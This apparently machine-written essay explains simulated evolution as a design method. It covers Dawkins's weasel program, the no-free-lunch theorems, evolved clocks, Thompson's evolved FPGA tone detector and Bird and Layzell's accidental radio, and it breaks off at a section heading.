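# Simulated evolution as a design method, and whether it could produce minds

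## How selection in a computer designs things

Simulated evolution is a design method in which a computer program makes many varied copies of a design, scores each copy, and makes the next round of copies from the ones that scored best. Such a program is called an evolutionary algorithm, and the field that studies them is called evolutionary computation. Engineers have used the method since the 1960s, mostly on problems where they can tell a good design from a bad one but don't know how to produce a good one. It has produced electronic circuits, antennas, robot bodies and working software. Natural selection produced the human brain, which raises the question of whether selection inside a computer could produce a mind, and how much computing that would take.

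### The loop

The details vary a lot between programs, but nearly all of them run through the same steps:

1. Encode: choose a code in which to write designs down, and fill a first population with random examples.
2. Build: turn each code into the design it describes, usually in a simulation.
3. Score: measure how well each design does the job.
4. Select: pick parents, favouring the high scorers.
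5. Vary: copy the parents with changes, to make a new population.
6. Repeat from step 2 until some design is good enough or time runs out.

Following biology, researchers call the coded description the genotype and the design that results from it the phenotype. For a turbine blade, the genotype might be twenty numbers for curvature and thickness, and the phenotype the blade itself. Harris (2008), in *The Model Student*, published code that separates the genotype, a list of whole numbers, from the phenotype, a list of continuous features, and uses a function named "develop" to convert the first into the second. In most programs this conversion is trivial. Clegg (2008), in *An Introduction to Evolution for Computer Scientists*, considers this a weakness, because in animals and plants the long process of growth from gene to body provides much of the channelling of mutations into viable forms.

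The fitness function gives each design a score, and selection can use the scores in several ways. In roulette-wheel selection, each design's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness. In tournament selection, a few designs compete and the best becomes a parent. Harris's program pairs off the offspring at random and, where one clearly beats the other, keeps the better one 90% of the time. Weak designs therefore survive now and then, which helps keep some variety in the population.

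Variation comes from mutation, which makes a random change to one genotype, and crossover, which combines two. In the simplest version of crossover, the program cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the tails, so 111111 and 000000, cut after the second digit, become 110000 and 001111. Many programs also use elitism, copying the best design unchanged into the next generation so that mutation cannot lose it.

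The program needs only a score for each design, with no explanation of why one beats another, whereas gradient-based optimisation needs to calculate how the score changes with each parameter. Engineers can therefore use evolution on almost anything they can measure.

### Where the method came from

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, since programming an adult mind directly looked like too much work. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this process would be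 faster than natural evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and a person who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it. Most evolutionary algorithms gave up the advantage of choosing changes to fix known weaknesses, because their mutations are random.

Several groups that had started independently produced working programs in the early 1960s. Lawrence Fogel evolved finite-state machines, simple devices that move between a fixed number of internal states as symbols arrive. Each machine had to predict the next symbol in a sequence, and Fogel kept and mutated the ones that predicted best. He published *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution* with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh in 1966. The reception was mixed. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, criticised random hill-climbing as inefficient,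 and in 1983 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote that every early attempt to make programs evolve had failed because the time needed grew exponentially with the length of the program. Clegg reports a later reply that nobody had substantiated this exponential growth, but adds that the number of possible designs does explode, especially when evolution works on programs.

Meanwhile, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel at the Technical University of Berlin were trying to solve hard numerical problems, and John Holland and his students were trying to understand adaptation in general. These groups and a later one developed the field's main approaches. Holland's genetic algorithm classically encodes a design as a fixed-length string of bits and relies heavily on crossover. The Berlin group's evolution strategy encodes a design as a list of real numbers, changes them by normally distributed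 random amounts, and lets the size of the changes evolve too. Genetic programming, which John Koza developed from the later 1980s, evolves computer programs, usually represented as trees, with parents swapping branches. The distinctions between these approaches have since faded. By 2000 David Fogel, a practitioner and historian of the field, thought that the labels conveyed little or no information about what a given program does.

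### The weasel program

The best-known demonstration of the loop is a toy example from the biologist Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Dawkins wanted to show how different natural selection is from pure luck. He took a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters counting the spaces. A random string of that length, drawn from 26 letters and a space, has one chance in 27^28, or about 10^40, of matching it.

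Dawkins's program began with a random string, made copies of it with occasional errors, picked the copy that most resembled the target, and bred from that. He called this cumulative selection, because each try starts from the best result so far. The program reached the target in 43 generations on its first run, and in 64 and 41 on two more. The first run took about half an hour in BASIC, a slow programming language, and a rewritten version took 11 seconds. Dawkins estimated that the same computer would have needed about 10^30 years to reach the target by single-step selection, his name for typing a fresh random string on each try.

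One can work out the speed of the process by hand. Suppose that the program makes 100 copies per generation, redraws each character with a probability of 5% from all 27 symbols, and keeps the parent if no copy beats it. Suppose also that 27 characters are already right and one is wrong. A copy hits the target if a mutation strikes the wrong character and happens to land on the right symbol (probability 0.05/27) while no mutation strikes any of the other 27 (probability 0.95^27, about one in four). Over 100 copies this gives

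$$\frac{0.05}{27}\times 0.95^{27}\times 100 \approx 0.046$$

per generation, so the last letter takes about 22 generations on average. The letter before it takes about 11. At the start, when nearly everything is wrong, a typical batch of 100 contains four or five improved copies and the score rises almost every time.

A programming tutorial, *Evolution works!*, prints a complete run with the same number of copies and the same mutation rate. The score climbed from 2 to 17 in the first 16 generations, and the remaining 11 letters took another 30. The last letter took only 5 generations, and a wait that short would be expected in about one run in five. This version never explicitly keeps the parent, but roughly a quarter of the copies escape mutation, so the parent survives anyway. With selection switched off and everything else unchanged, the best string had between 2 and 4 correct letters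 throughout the 50 generations shown.

The weasel program is evidence that cumulative selection is enormously faster than guessing. It can't be evidence that selection discovers designs nobody has thought of, because it contains its answer from the beginning. Dawkins called the model misleading because it judges each string by resemblance to a distant target, while living things have no such target and their selection depends only on short-term survival and reproduction. An engineer who evolves a bracket is in between. She wants it to carry a given load and can measure which of two brackets carries more, but she has no drawing of the best bracket to compare them with.

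The toy example is also unusually easy because each letter is scored independently, so every wrong string has some one-letter change that improves it. The parts of a machine depend on one another, so there may be no change to a single part that improves the machine.

Working in small steps can be slower than guessing when a design has to get only one thing right, but it is faster when many things must be right together. Harris calculated how many tries it takes to get a number between 0 and 99 up to 50 or more. Guessing takes two on average. Moving up or down by one at random, and keeping the better value 90% of the time, takes nearly 190. But when several numbers must all reach 50 at once, each extra number doubles the guesses needed. At 17 numbers, guessing takes about 131,000 tries and the step-by-step method takes fewer.

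### Why similar designs must have similar scores

A fitness landscape is an imagined plain on which every possible design has a place, with similar designs next to each other and the height of the ground at each point representing the design's score. The weasel program's landscape is a single hill that slopes up to one summit from every direction, so a population only has to keep climbing to reach the top.

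Most landscapes have many summits, and a population can get stuck on a low one from which every small change leads down. A standard test is the Rastrigin function, a mathematical surface with many pits, where the goal is to find the deepest. In the tutorial, a genetic algorithm searched the two-variable version with 50 designs per generation, keeping the best two each time, with a crossover probability of 0.8 and a mutation probability of 0.1. After 1,000 generations it had come within 0.00005 of the true minimum on both axes. This is a good result, but the problem is small. On harder problems, populations often settle too early, when crossover no longer produces offspring better than their parents. Clegg describes one proposed remedy, an encoding that adjusts itself during the run. It looked promising on smooth bowl-shaped landscapes but did worse than a plain genetic algorithm on landscapes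 with many peaks.

It is easy to construct a landscape on which selection does not help. If the weasel program gave a string a score of 1 for matching the target perfectly and 0 otherwise, the landscape would be flat except for a single spike. A string with 27 correct letters would score no better than gibberish, so selection would have nothing to favour and the program would be back to one chance in 10^40 per try. The method depends on partial success raising the score, and on small mutations usually changing the score only slightly.

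Selection also requires offspring to resemble their parents. Dawkins pointed out that clouds sometimes break up into smaller clouds, but no lineage of weasel-shaped clouds ever forms, because a daughter cloud resembles its parent no more than it resembles any other cloud. An encoding in which one mutation scrambles the whole design has the same defect.

### No free lunch

The mathematicians Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved how complete this dependence on the landscape is. They considered a finite set of designs, a finite set of possible scores, and every possible way of assigning scores to designs. Each such assignment is a fitness function, f. An algorithm tries m different designs and so produces a list of m scores, which they write as d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

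$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Averaged over all possible fitness functions, any two algorithms are equally likely to produce any given list of scores. Every measure of success that the theorem covers depends only on that list, so all algorithms perform equally well on average, including blind guessing and an algorithm that heads downhill when the goal is to go up.

Suppose, for example, that there are three designs and each scores either 0 or 1. There are eight ways to assign the scores. Whatever order an algorithm tries the designs in, even if it uses the first score to choose the second design, it will produce each of the eight possible score sequences exactly once across the eight assignments. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, reports an explanation by the computer scientist Joseph Culberson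 that averaging over all functions is the same as drawing each score at random when the algorithm first evaluates that design. Under this averaging, the scores seen so far carry no information about the next one.

The theorem did correct a real mistake. David Goldberg wrote a textbook that introduced many engineers to genetic algorithms. He had argued, as *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) recounts, that conventional methods suit only a narrow class of problems while evolutionary algorithms do well across a much wider range. That claim is false if "wider range" means every possible problem. McDermott likens the theorem to the proof that perpetual motion machines cannot exist.

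This result doesn't show that evolution is no better than guessing at real design problems, though people often read it that way. Nearly all of the functions in the average are noise, with no hills. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for the tie. It holds over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation and every function in it is equally likely. "Closed under permutation" means that shuffling any function's scores among the designs always gives a function that is also in the set. For the weasel, the set would have to include every reshuffling of the scores among the 10^40 strings, so that a string one letter short of the target might score zero. No engineer wants to solve those problems, and researchers have shown that familiar classes, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities,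 fail the condition. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) treats restricting the class of problems as the way any algorithm can gain an advantage.

Wolpert and McDermott disagree about how reassuring this is. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that it isn't enough for real problems to be a special selection. An algorithm does well only if it matches the particular selection it faces, and if it matches some selections better than a rival does, it must match others worse. McDermott replies that researchers have already done much of this matching. For decades they have kept the algorithms that worked and dropped those that didn't, so a "generic" genetic algorithm is adapted to the kinds of problem people care about. Wolpert is right about the logic, since no theorem guarantees that the next problem will resemble the previous ones. McDermott's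 claim is empirical and has to be judged by what evolutionary algorithms have managed to design.

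## Clocks evolved from gears, hands and pendulums

A clock is a harder test for selection than a line of Shakespeare, because most of its parts do nothing useful until other parts are in place. It is also the standard example of a thing that must have had a designer. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley wrote that if he kicked a stone on a heath and someone asked how it had got there, he might answer that it had lain there forever. He could not say the same of a watch, because a watch is too intricate to have come about without a watchmaker, and he argued that the same is true of living things.

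A common reply to Paley, that living things reproduce and watches don't, also needs variation and selection. Reproduction alone doesn't settle the matter, because Paley had already considered a watch that produces another watch, in the second chapter of *Natural Theology*.

*Evolution IS a Blind Watchmaker* (2007), a YouTube video by the user cdk007, describes a simulation in which clocks have all of this. It responds to the argument, cruder than Paley's, that a heap of watch parts will never fall together into a working watch. cdk007 agrees that it won't, but replies that no biologist thinks complex things form in one go.

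cdk007 wrote the program in MATLAB, a language for numerical work. The genotype of each clock was a matrix, a grid of numbers that described its parts and their connections. The parts were gears, hands, springs and ratchets. The program bred and tested the clocks but couldn't draw them, so cdk007 drew the pictures in the video by hand from the matrices. According to viewers who discussed the video under Freethought Blogs' *How to evolve a watch*, the program compared three clocks at a time, killed the worst timekeeper and bred from the other two. One viewer pointed out that the two best clocks could never die under this scheme, which makes it a form of elitism.

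The populations began with pendulums, which were followed by what cdk007 called proto-clocks, and then by clocks with one, two, three and sometimes four hands. In some runs the population went from pendulums to three-handed clocks in about a hundred generations, and each change from one form to the next took only about ten. 24hourtime.info's *How to grow clocks* (2008) points out that a dial in one of the clocks took 86,817 seconds to go round. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this clock would lose about seven minutes a day.

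### What the program rewarded

cdk007 said that selection favoured accurate timekeeping and that the program imposed no goal on the design. The evidence offered for this was that every run ended with a differently constructed clock.

cdk007 also posted the code, and some readers of Freethought Blogs who opened it described a more specific rule. The program first checked whether a clock had a working pendulum, and one reader thought that any clock without one scored zero. It then checked whether the gears locked up. If they turned, it compared their speeds with set intervals such as a second, a minute and an hour. A hand that turned at one of these rates earned far more than a gear that turned at the same rate without a hand.

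The rule therefore gave credit in stages that look a lot like the forms that evolved. If nothing without a pendulum can score, pendulums are bound to evolve first. The staged credit probably also sped up evolution. A gear that turns once a minute already earns points, so a later mutation only has to put a hand on it. The reader who reported the large bonus for hands suggested deleting the credit for gears, so that a clock would need both the right gear and a hand on it before it gained anything. He couldn't test the idea because he didn't have MATLAB.

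In one run four-handed clocks appeared and then lost out to three-handed ones, which puzzled viewers in MetaFilter's *Clock Evolution Model* (2007). One of them proposed a formula that would explain it. He was guessing from the video and had not read the code, but the guess is instructive. Suppose that each hand has a period of x seconds, that the nearest target is T, and that the hand earns

$$e^{-k(x-T)^2}$$

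points. The score is 1 for a perfect hand and falls towards 0 as the error grows, and k sets how fast it falls. Take k = 5. Three hands that are each off by a tenth of a second earn about 2.9 points between them, while four hands that are each off by half a second earn only 1.1. With k = 0.5 the four sloppy hands win, by 3.5 to 3.0. So a small change in how strictly the program punished errors could decide how many hands the winning clock had.

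### Whether the rule already contained the clock

Several viewers complained that cdk007 had put the answer into the scoring rule. *Intelligent design in genetic algorithms* (2008), a programmer's blog post, makes the complaint most carefully. It argues that a pendulum that isn't connected to a spring just hangs there, so it measures time less well than a loose spring, which at least takes a certain time to unwind. Only someone who already knows how clocks work would give the pendulum points. The post proposes a neutral rule under which anything that moves beats anything that doesn't, steady motion beats motion that slows down, and motion at the right pace beats motion that is too fast or too slow.

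Defenders of the video replied that creationists had chosen the goal themselves by naming a clock as the thing that can't evolve, so any test of their claim had to reward clocks. They also pointed out that the parts could connect in any way and that the program scored only what the assembly did. A MetaFilter reader added that real organisms face similar demands, comparing the need to tell the time in cdk007's world to the need to tolerate oxygen on Earth.

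These replies are right about most of the mechanism. The weasel program stored its whole answer, whereas this one stored a list of periods and had to find gears and connections that produce them. But requiring a pendulum supplies part of the solution, and so, to a lesser extent, does giving credit for a gear with no hand. If the readers described the code correctly, cdk007's claim to have imposed no goal on the design was too strong.

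Another viewer compared the program to one that joins ready-made arms, wings and heads at random and keeps whatever can run or fly. He didn't think this should be called evolution. That seems too harsh, since the clocks did inherit, vary and compete. But he was right that the program started with gears and ratchets that somebody had already designed for clocks. That doesn't matter for refuting a claim about a heap of watch parts, but it leaves most of Paley's question open, because Paley would also want to know where the gears came from.

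### The remake with physics

Eighteen years after the video, Silva and Colombini (2025) tried something close to the neutral rule in *Clock Evolves*, the report of an undergraduate project at the State University of Campinas in Brazil. They criticized cdk007's program for multiplying matrices without simulating the clocks as physical objects, defining good timekeeping loosely, starting from a fixed number of parts, and giving the clocks an outside source of power.

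Silva and Colombini built their clocks in a two-dimensional physics engine, a program that works out how solid objects move and collide. Two gears on one axle have to sit one behind the other, so they gave the simulation a front plane and a back plane, and parts collided only with parts in the same plane. The parts were beams, gears, V-shaped anchors, and pins, which could join two parts or fix one part to the background. The clocks had no motor, so all their energy had to come from gravity. Silva and Colombini first built a clock by hand to make sure that a working one was possible in the simulation.

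Each run started with empty designs, and the program added and removed parts at random, with additions and removals equally likely at 25 parts. A generation normally had 100 designs. The best three became the parents of the next generation, with weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and each child received one mutation. The program also used elitism, which can stop a population from changing. To prevent this, it shuffled designs with equal scores before choosing parents, which let harmless changes build up. No run lasted longer than a week.

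Silva and Colombini tried five fitness functions, none of which referred to pendulums, hands or hours. The first counted the different states the whole design passed through before returning to an earlier one. They reasoned that a deterministic simulation repeats exactly from that point, so a clock with a longer cycle can distinguish more moments.

The first design to do well was a gear jammed in the top edge of the simulated space. The program could place parts on top of each other or across the edge, and the physics engine shook these parts to separate them. The jammed gear vibrated and crept slowly to the right, so the simulation ran for a very long time before any state repeated. This was an exploit, a way of scoring well that the experimenters did not intend. They changed the program to discard any offspring with overlapping parts and make another.

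After the fix, the same function produced three separate pendulums by generation 75: a beam and two gears of different sizes, each swinging from its own pin. The first appeared around generation 60, the second at 63 and the third at 71. They scored well because the arrangement repeats only when all three return to their starting positions together, which takes the least common multiple of their periods. Pendulums with periods of 9, 10 and 11 steps, for instance, realign only every 990 steps. In 2007 a MetaFilter reader had wondered why clocks with several pendulums never took over cdk007's population, but they did take over here, under a rule that rewarded them.

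These long cycles made the simulation slow, so the second function tracked each part separately and stopped once every part had repeated a state. By generation 425, evolution under this function had produced a double pendulum, a beam hanging from a gear that itself swung from a pin. A double pendulum's motion is very hard to predict, so it would make a poor clock. It won because a part that moves erratically takes a long time to repeat a state.

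Silva and Colombini then tried to reward regularity. Once every part had repeated six times, their third function gave points for intervals that were both long and even. The best design of generation 607 was an anchor held near one end by two pins, so that it worked as an arm. A gear fell onto the arm, which repeatedly threw it up against the ceiling and the side wall until the energy ran out and the gear settled into a small wobble. The best score in the population sometimes fell during this run, although elitism should have made that impossible. The same design must have scored differently at different times, and Silva and Colombini never found out why. This is a serious problem because they had relied on determinism to guarantee that the clocks were precise.

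The fourth function ended a test when no part had entered a new state for 100 steps, and gave a point whenever a part returned to an earlier state. This run was the longest, at 4,814 generations, and a single swinging beam earned almost all the points. Silva and Colombini think the beam scored well because it was losing energy, which changed its swing slightly, took it into new states and restarted the 100-step count. The fifth function added a point for every collision. That run lasted only 14 generations, partly because of a computing fault, and ended with two pendulums.

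Silva and Colombini also ran the third function with a population of 10. After 3,374 generations and more than 33,000 designs, there were still only loose parts. With a population of 100, the same function had produced its first pendulum at generation 19, after about 1,900 designs. They attribute the small population's failure to elitism combined with too few mutations, which seems plausible, though this was only one run.

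They conclude that every run with 100 designs produced functional clocks, but their minimum standard for a clock was that some part should still be moving after five seconds. Any pendulum or a gear bouncing off a ceiling would pass. None of the designs they describe has one gear driving another, or anything like a hand. They acknowledge that the results were very far from what they expected and would be useless for telling the time. They also concede that the ready-made parts and the scoring rules express their own idea of a clock, so they had not eliminated the designer.

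The remake weakens one part of the case against cdk007. Pendulums appeared repeatedly under rules that never mentioned them, so cdk007 may not have needed to make them compulsory. But in a world with pins, gravity and no motor, little else keeps moving. The remake's failure to get past pendulums suggests that cdk007's staged credit for gears and hands was responsible for most of the later progress. It doesn't prove this, because Silva and Colombini changed the physics and removed the power source at the same time as they changed the rule. Somebody would have to run both kinds of rule in one simulator to find out which change mattered.

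### Clocks made of genes

Most organisms have evolved clocks in which genes, rather than mechanical parts, keep time by switching one another on and off in a daily rhythm. Researchers have evolved simulated versions of these clocks, in which the genotype describes which genes affect which others and how strongly.

Knabe, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), in *Evolving Biological Clocks using Genetic Regulatory Networks*, evolved networks of five or nine genes to produce a regular rhythm in response to a repeating signal. In some runs the signal was noisy, and in some it cut out twice during the network's life. Each network's error was its total distance from the desired rhythm over 400 time steps. Random networks had an average error of about 200, and the best evolved network, which had a clean signal, had an error of less than 1. A later version of the work, *Genetic regulatory network models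 of biological clocks*, reports that evolved networks could also adapt to a signal with a new period and reset themselves, although nobody had selected for these abilities.

Real daily clocks are more complicated than timekeeping alone seems to require. They have several feedback loops, in which a gene's activity eventually affects the gene itself, and light acts on them at several points. Troein, Locke and colleagues (2009), in *Weather and Seasons Together Demand Complex Biological Clocks*, used simulated evolution to find out what makes this complexity worthwhile. Their networks had up to four genes, which already allows more than 10^8 different arrangements. One gene had to be active in the three hours after dawn and another in the three hours before dusk. If G₁ and G₂ are the levels of the two genes, the fitness function depended mainly on two fractions:

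$$\frac{\int_{\text{dawn}}^{\text{dawn}+3} G_1\,dt}{\int_0^{24} G_1\,dt}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\int_{\text{dusk}-3}^{\text{dusk}} G_2\,dt}{\int_0^{24} G_2\,dt}$$

Each is the share of a gene's daily activity that falls inside its window. The function combined these shares so that a single very low one gave the network a low overall score. It did not reward oscillation itself, which earlier experimenters had usually selected for directly.

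Troein and colleagues kept these timing goals and varied the light. They evolved 5,000 networks, examined the best 50 from each set of conditions, and removed every connection a network could lose while keeping 95% of its fitness. When every day had 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, about 80% of the best networks shared one simple design. Light switched the dawn gene on and, after a delay, off again, and the dusk gene followed later. This design works like an hourglass turned over every morning, and none of these networks kept a rhythm in constant conditions. Moving dusk at random by up to two hours made no difference.

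When only the seasons varied, with nine day lengths from 6 to 18 hours, the networks used more light inputs but still had few feedback loops and rarely oscillated. When dusk was also unpredictable, the number of feedback loops rose sharply, and many more networks kept up a roughly daily rhythm in constant light or darkness. Networks evolved on a year of real light measurements from Harvard Forest in Massachusetts were the most complex and the most likely to oscillate. A plausible explanation is that a fixed delay after dawn can't predict dusk when the seasons change, and yesterday's dusk doesn't reliably predict today's when the weather shifts it, so a network does better if it carries some timing information over from one day to the next.

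The result depends partly on a small penalty that Troein and colleagues applied to every connection and light input. Without the penalty, feedback loops appeared in many networks even when all the days were identical and the loops weren't needed. Complexity can therefore arise in an easy environment without being useful. Varied days and weather made it useful enough to survive the penalty.

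## Circuits evolved in real hardware: a tone detector and an accidental radio

The simulated clocks could use only the physics that somebody had programmed. Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, removed that limit by scoring their designs on real hardware. In this method, called intrinsic evolution, the program sets up each candidate as a physical circuit, measures its output and breeds from the best. A circuit can then benefit from anything in the hardware or the room that affects its output, whether or not the experimenter knows about it. Thompson evolved a working circuit that he couldn't fully explain. Layzell was trying to evolve oscillators, and some of his circuits turned out to be radio receivers.

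### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip that a computer can quickly rewire. It contains a grid of cells, each of which can perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment on a 10 by 10 corner of a chip with 64 by 64 cells. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that set what each of the 100 cells did and where its signals went. No setting could damage the chip, so the program could try any string.

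The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock, a regular signal that keeps the parts in step, or a resistor and capacitor, which together take a known time to charge, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a millisecond, more than 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

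To score a circuit, the equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. If i_t is the total for burst t, and S₁ and S₁₀ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, the fitness was

$$\frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

A circuit scored well if its average output differed a lot between the two tones, regardless of which tone got the higher voltage. Thompson made the constants k₁ and k₂ almost equal, adjusting them so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. When they were exactly equal, a slight measurement error gave such wires a small score, and the population never evolved beyond them. He had also tried a cruder rule that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those runs failed, and he concluded that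 the score has to register very small improvements.

The population had 50 circuits. To make each new generation, the program copied the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49, with a crossover probability of 0.7 and an average of 2.7 mutations per genotype. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, though the waveforms looked very strange. Thompson said the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem absurd to a digital designer. The behaviour looked perfect at generation 3,500, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about 4,100, and Thompson ended the run after 5,000. Each test took five seconds, so the experiment took two to three weeks.

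### What Thompson could and could not explain

Thompson first removed everything that had no path to the output, which left about half of the circuit. He then fixed cells at constant values, a few more each time, as long as performance didn't drop. Only 32 of the 100 cells affected performance.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value made the circuit perform much worse, although no other cell used the result of its logical operation. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

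The rest is clearer in outline. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies voltages, and digital designers follow rules that keep the transistors fully on or fully off. Thompson's fitness function didn't enforce those rules, so the circuit worked as an analogue system built from digital parts. A person designing it on paper would have had to consider all the electrical interactions between the pieces of metal and silicon at once. Thompson also thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, but he didn't compare it with one.

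The small number of working cells may be partly a side effect of mutation. Mutations are less likely to harm a circuit that depends on fewer cells, so more of its offspring keep their parent's score.

The chip stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly over that ten-degree range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones became unsteady, with brief pulses to the wrong voltage. The circuit got worse gradually outside its range. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, says that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, which is roughly right but makes it sound more fragile than Thompson found it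 to be.

According to the same collection, the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its particular chip. Thompson suspected this too, but the test he reported was on a different region of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. To get circuits that would work anywhere, he proposed scoring each design on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures and supply voltages.

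### Repeating the experiment

Xilinx, the manufacturer, soon discontinued the chip. Newer FPGAs had secret or encrypted configuration formats, which made this kind of experiment very difficult until engineers worked out the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used the iCE40 to repeat an experiment from before the tone detector, in which Thompson evolved an oscillator to pulse at a set frequency. Their best circuit reached the target, but its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz.

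Whitley and colleagues also ran the test that Thompson's paper had left out. They loaded the evolved oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the output recovered when the chip cooled. These results make it likely that Thompson's detector would also have had trouble on a second chip, although they come from a different circuit on a different chip. Even their hand-designed oscillator ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz on four supposedly identical chips.

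A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported successfully repeating the tone detector experiment itself on an iCE40, so the result did not depend on an oddity of Thompson's equipment. The new setup could reconfigure the chip at over 130 times the rate of previous approaches. *Evolution in Materio*, a paper on computing with the physics of materials, describes a looser version of the experiment with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz, in which some attempts failed. Work on circuits without clocks has continued, for example in *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), which aims for runs lasting hours to days on a hobbyist's board.

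### The accidental radio

Layzell wanted to study evolved circuits that he could take apart and probe, which is nearly impossible inside an FPGA. He built an "evolvable motherboard" with sockets for components and about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect them in any combination. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, but Layzell left capacitors out because large ones are hard to fit on a chip.

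Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, selection had nothing to work on, so he also gave credit for any strong output, even noise. The fitness function was

$$F=\begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\bigr) & \text{if } f>60\text{ Hz}\\[2ex] a & \text{if } f\le 60\text{ Hz}\end{cases}$$

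Here a is the amplitude of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, or 2 milliseconds in all. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, so their ratio rewards a steady frequency. The constant k converts frequency to voltage, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 volts. The 60 Hz limit was meant to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

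Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored high, but an oscilloscope showed only a signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

Some invented numbers show how close the scores could be. Suppose that amplitude counts in volts, and that a true oscillator has an amplitude of 0.10, an average frequency of 24.8 kHz and readings that vary by 1%. It scores

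$$0.10 + 0.99\times 3\times\frac{24.8}{25}\approx 3.05$$

A receiver with an amplitude of 0.03 picks up a signal that averages 24.5 kHz and stays between 24 and 25 kHz during the test. It scores

$$0.03 + 0.96\times 3\times\frac{24.5}{25}\approx 2.85$$

or about 94% as much. The test covers only about 50 cycles at this frequency, and the receiver loses nothing if the signal wanders off afterwards. A circuit that amplified plain noise, with readings scattered between 5 and 45 kHz around an average of 25, would score only about 0.36. So the credit for strong output would first favour amplifiers, and an amplifier could then gain a great deal by picking up a steadier signal.

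This was an exploit. Layzell had guarded against a similar one by excluding mains hum, a stray signal that might have fooled the test. But the rule still couldn't distinguish a frequency that a circuit generated from one it received.

A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody's hand came near and fell again if the person was earthed. This is good evidence for the high impedance. The evidence that the signals came from computers is weaker, because the paper doesn't report a test with the computers switched off. Layzell said in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that he had reacted with respect and amusement, as one might to a child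 who solves a common problem in an original way.

Other circuits depended on equipment that Layzell had not thought of as part of the experiment. In earlier runs, some worked only while the measuring oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed through it to the zero-volt line. Some of the 25 kHz oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again, with the iron on or off, only if the computer reloaded them by setting the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits needed an initial electric charge that only this order left behind. Jason Lohn, who evolved hardware at NASA, told Salon about experiments in which a faulty wire had been powering the circuits, and many of the most promising ones failed when it was repaired.

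Even the successful oscillators remained obscure. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

### Whether a simulation could produce a new sense

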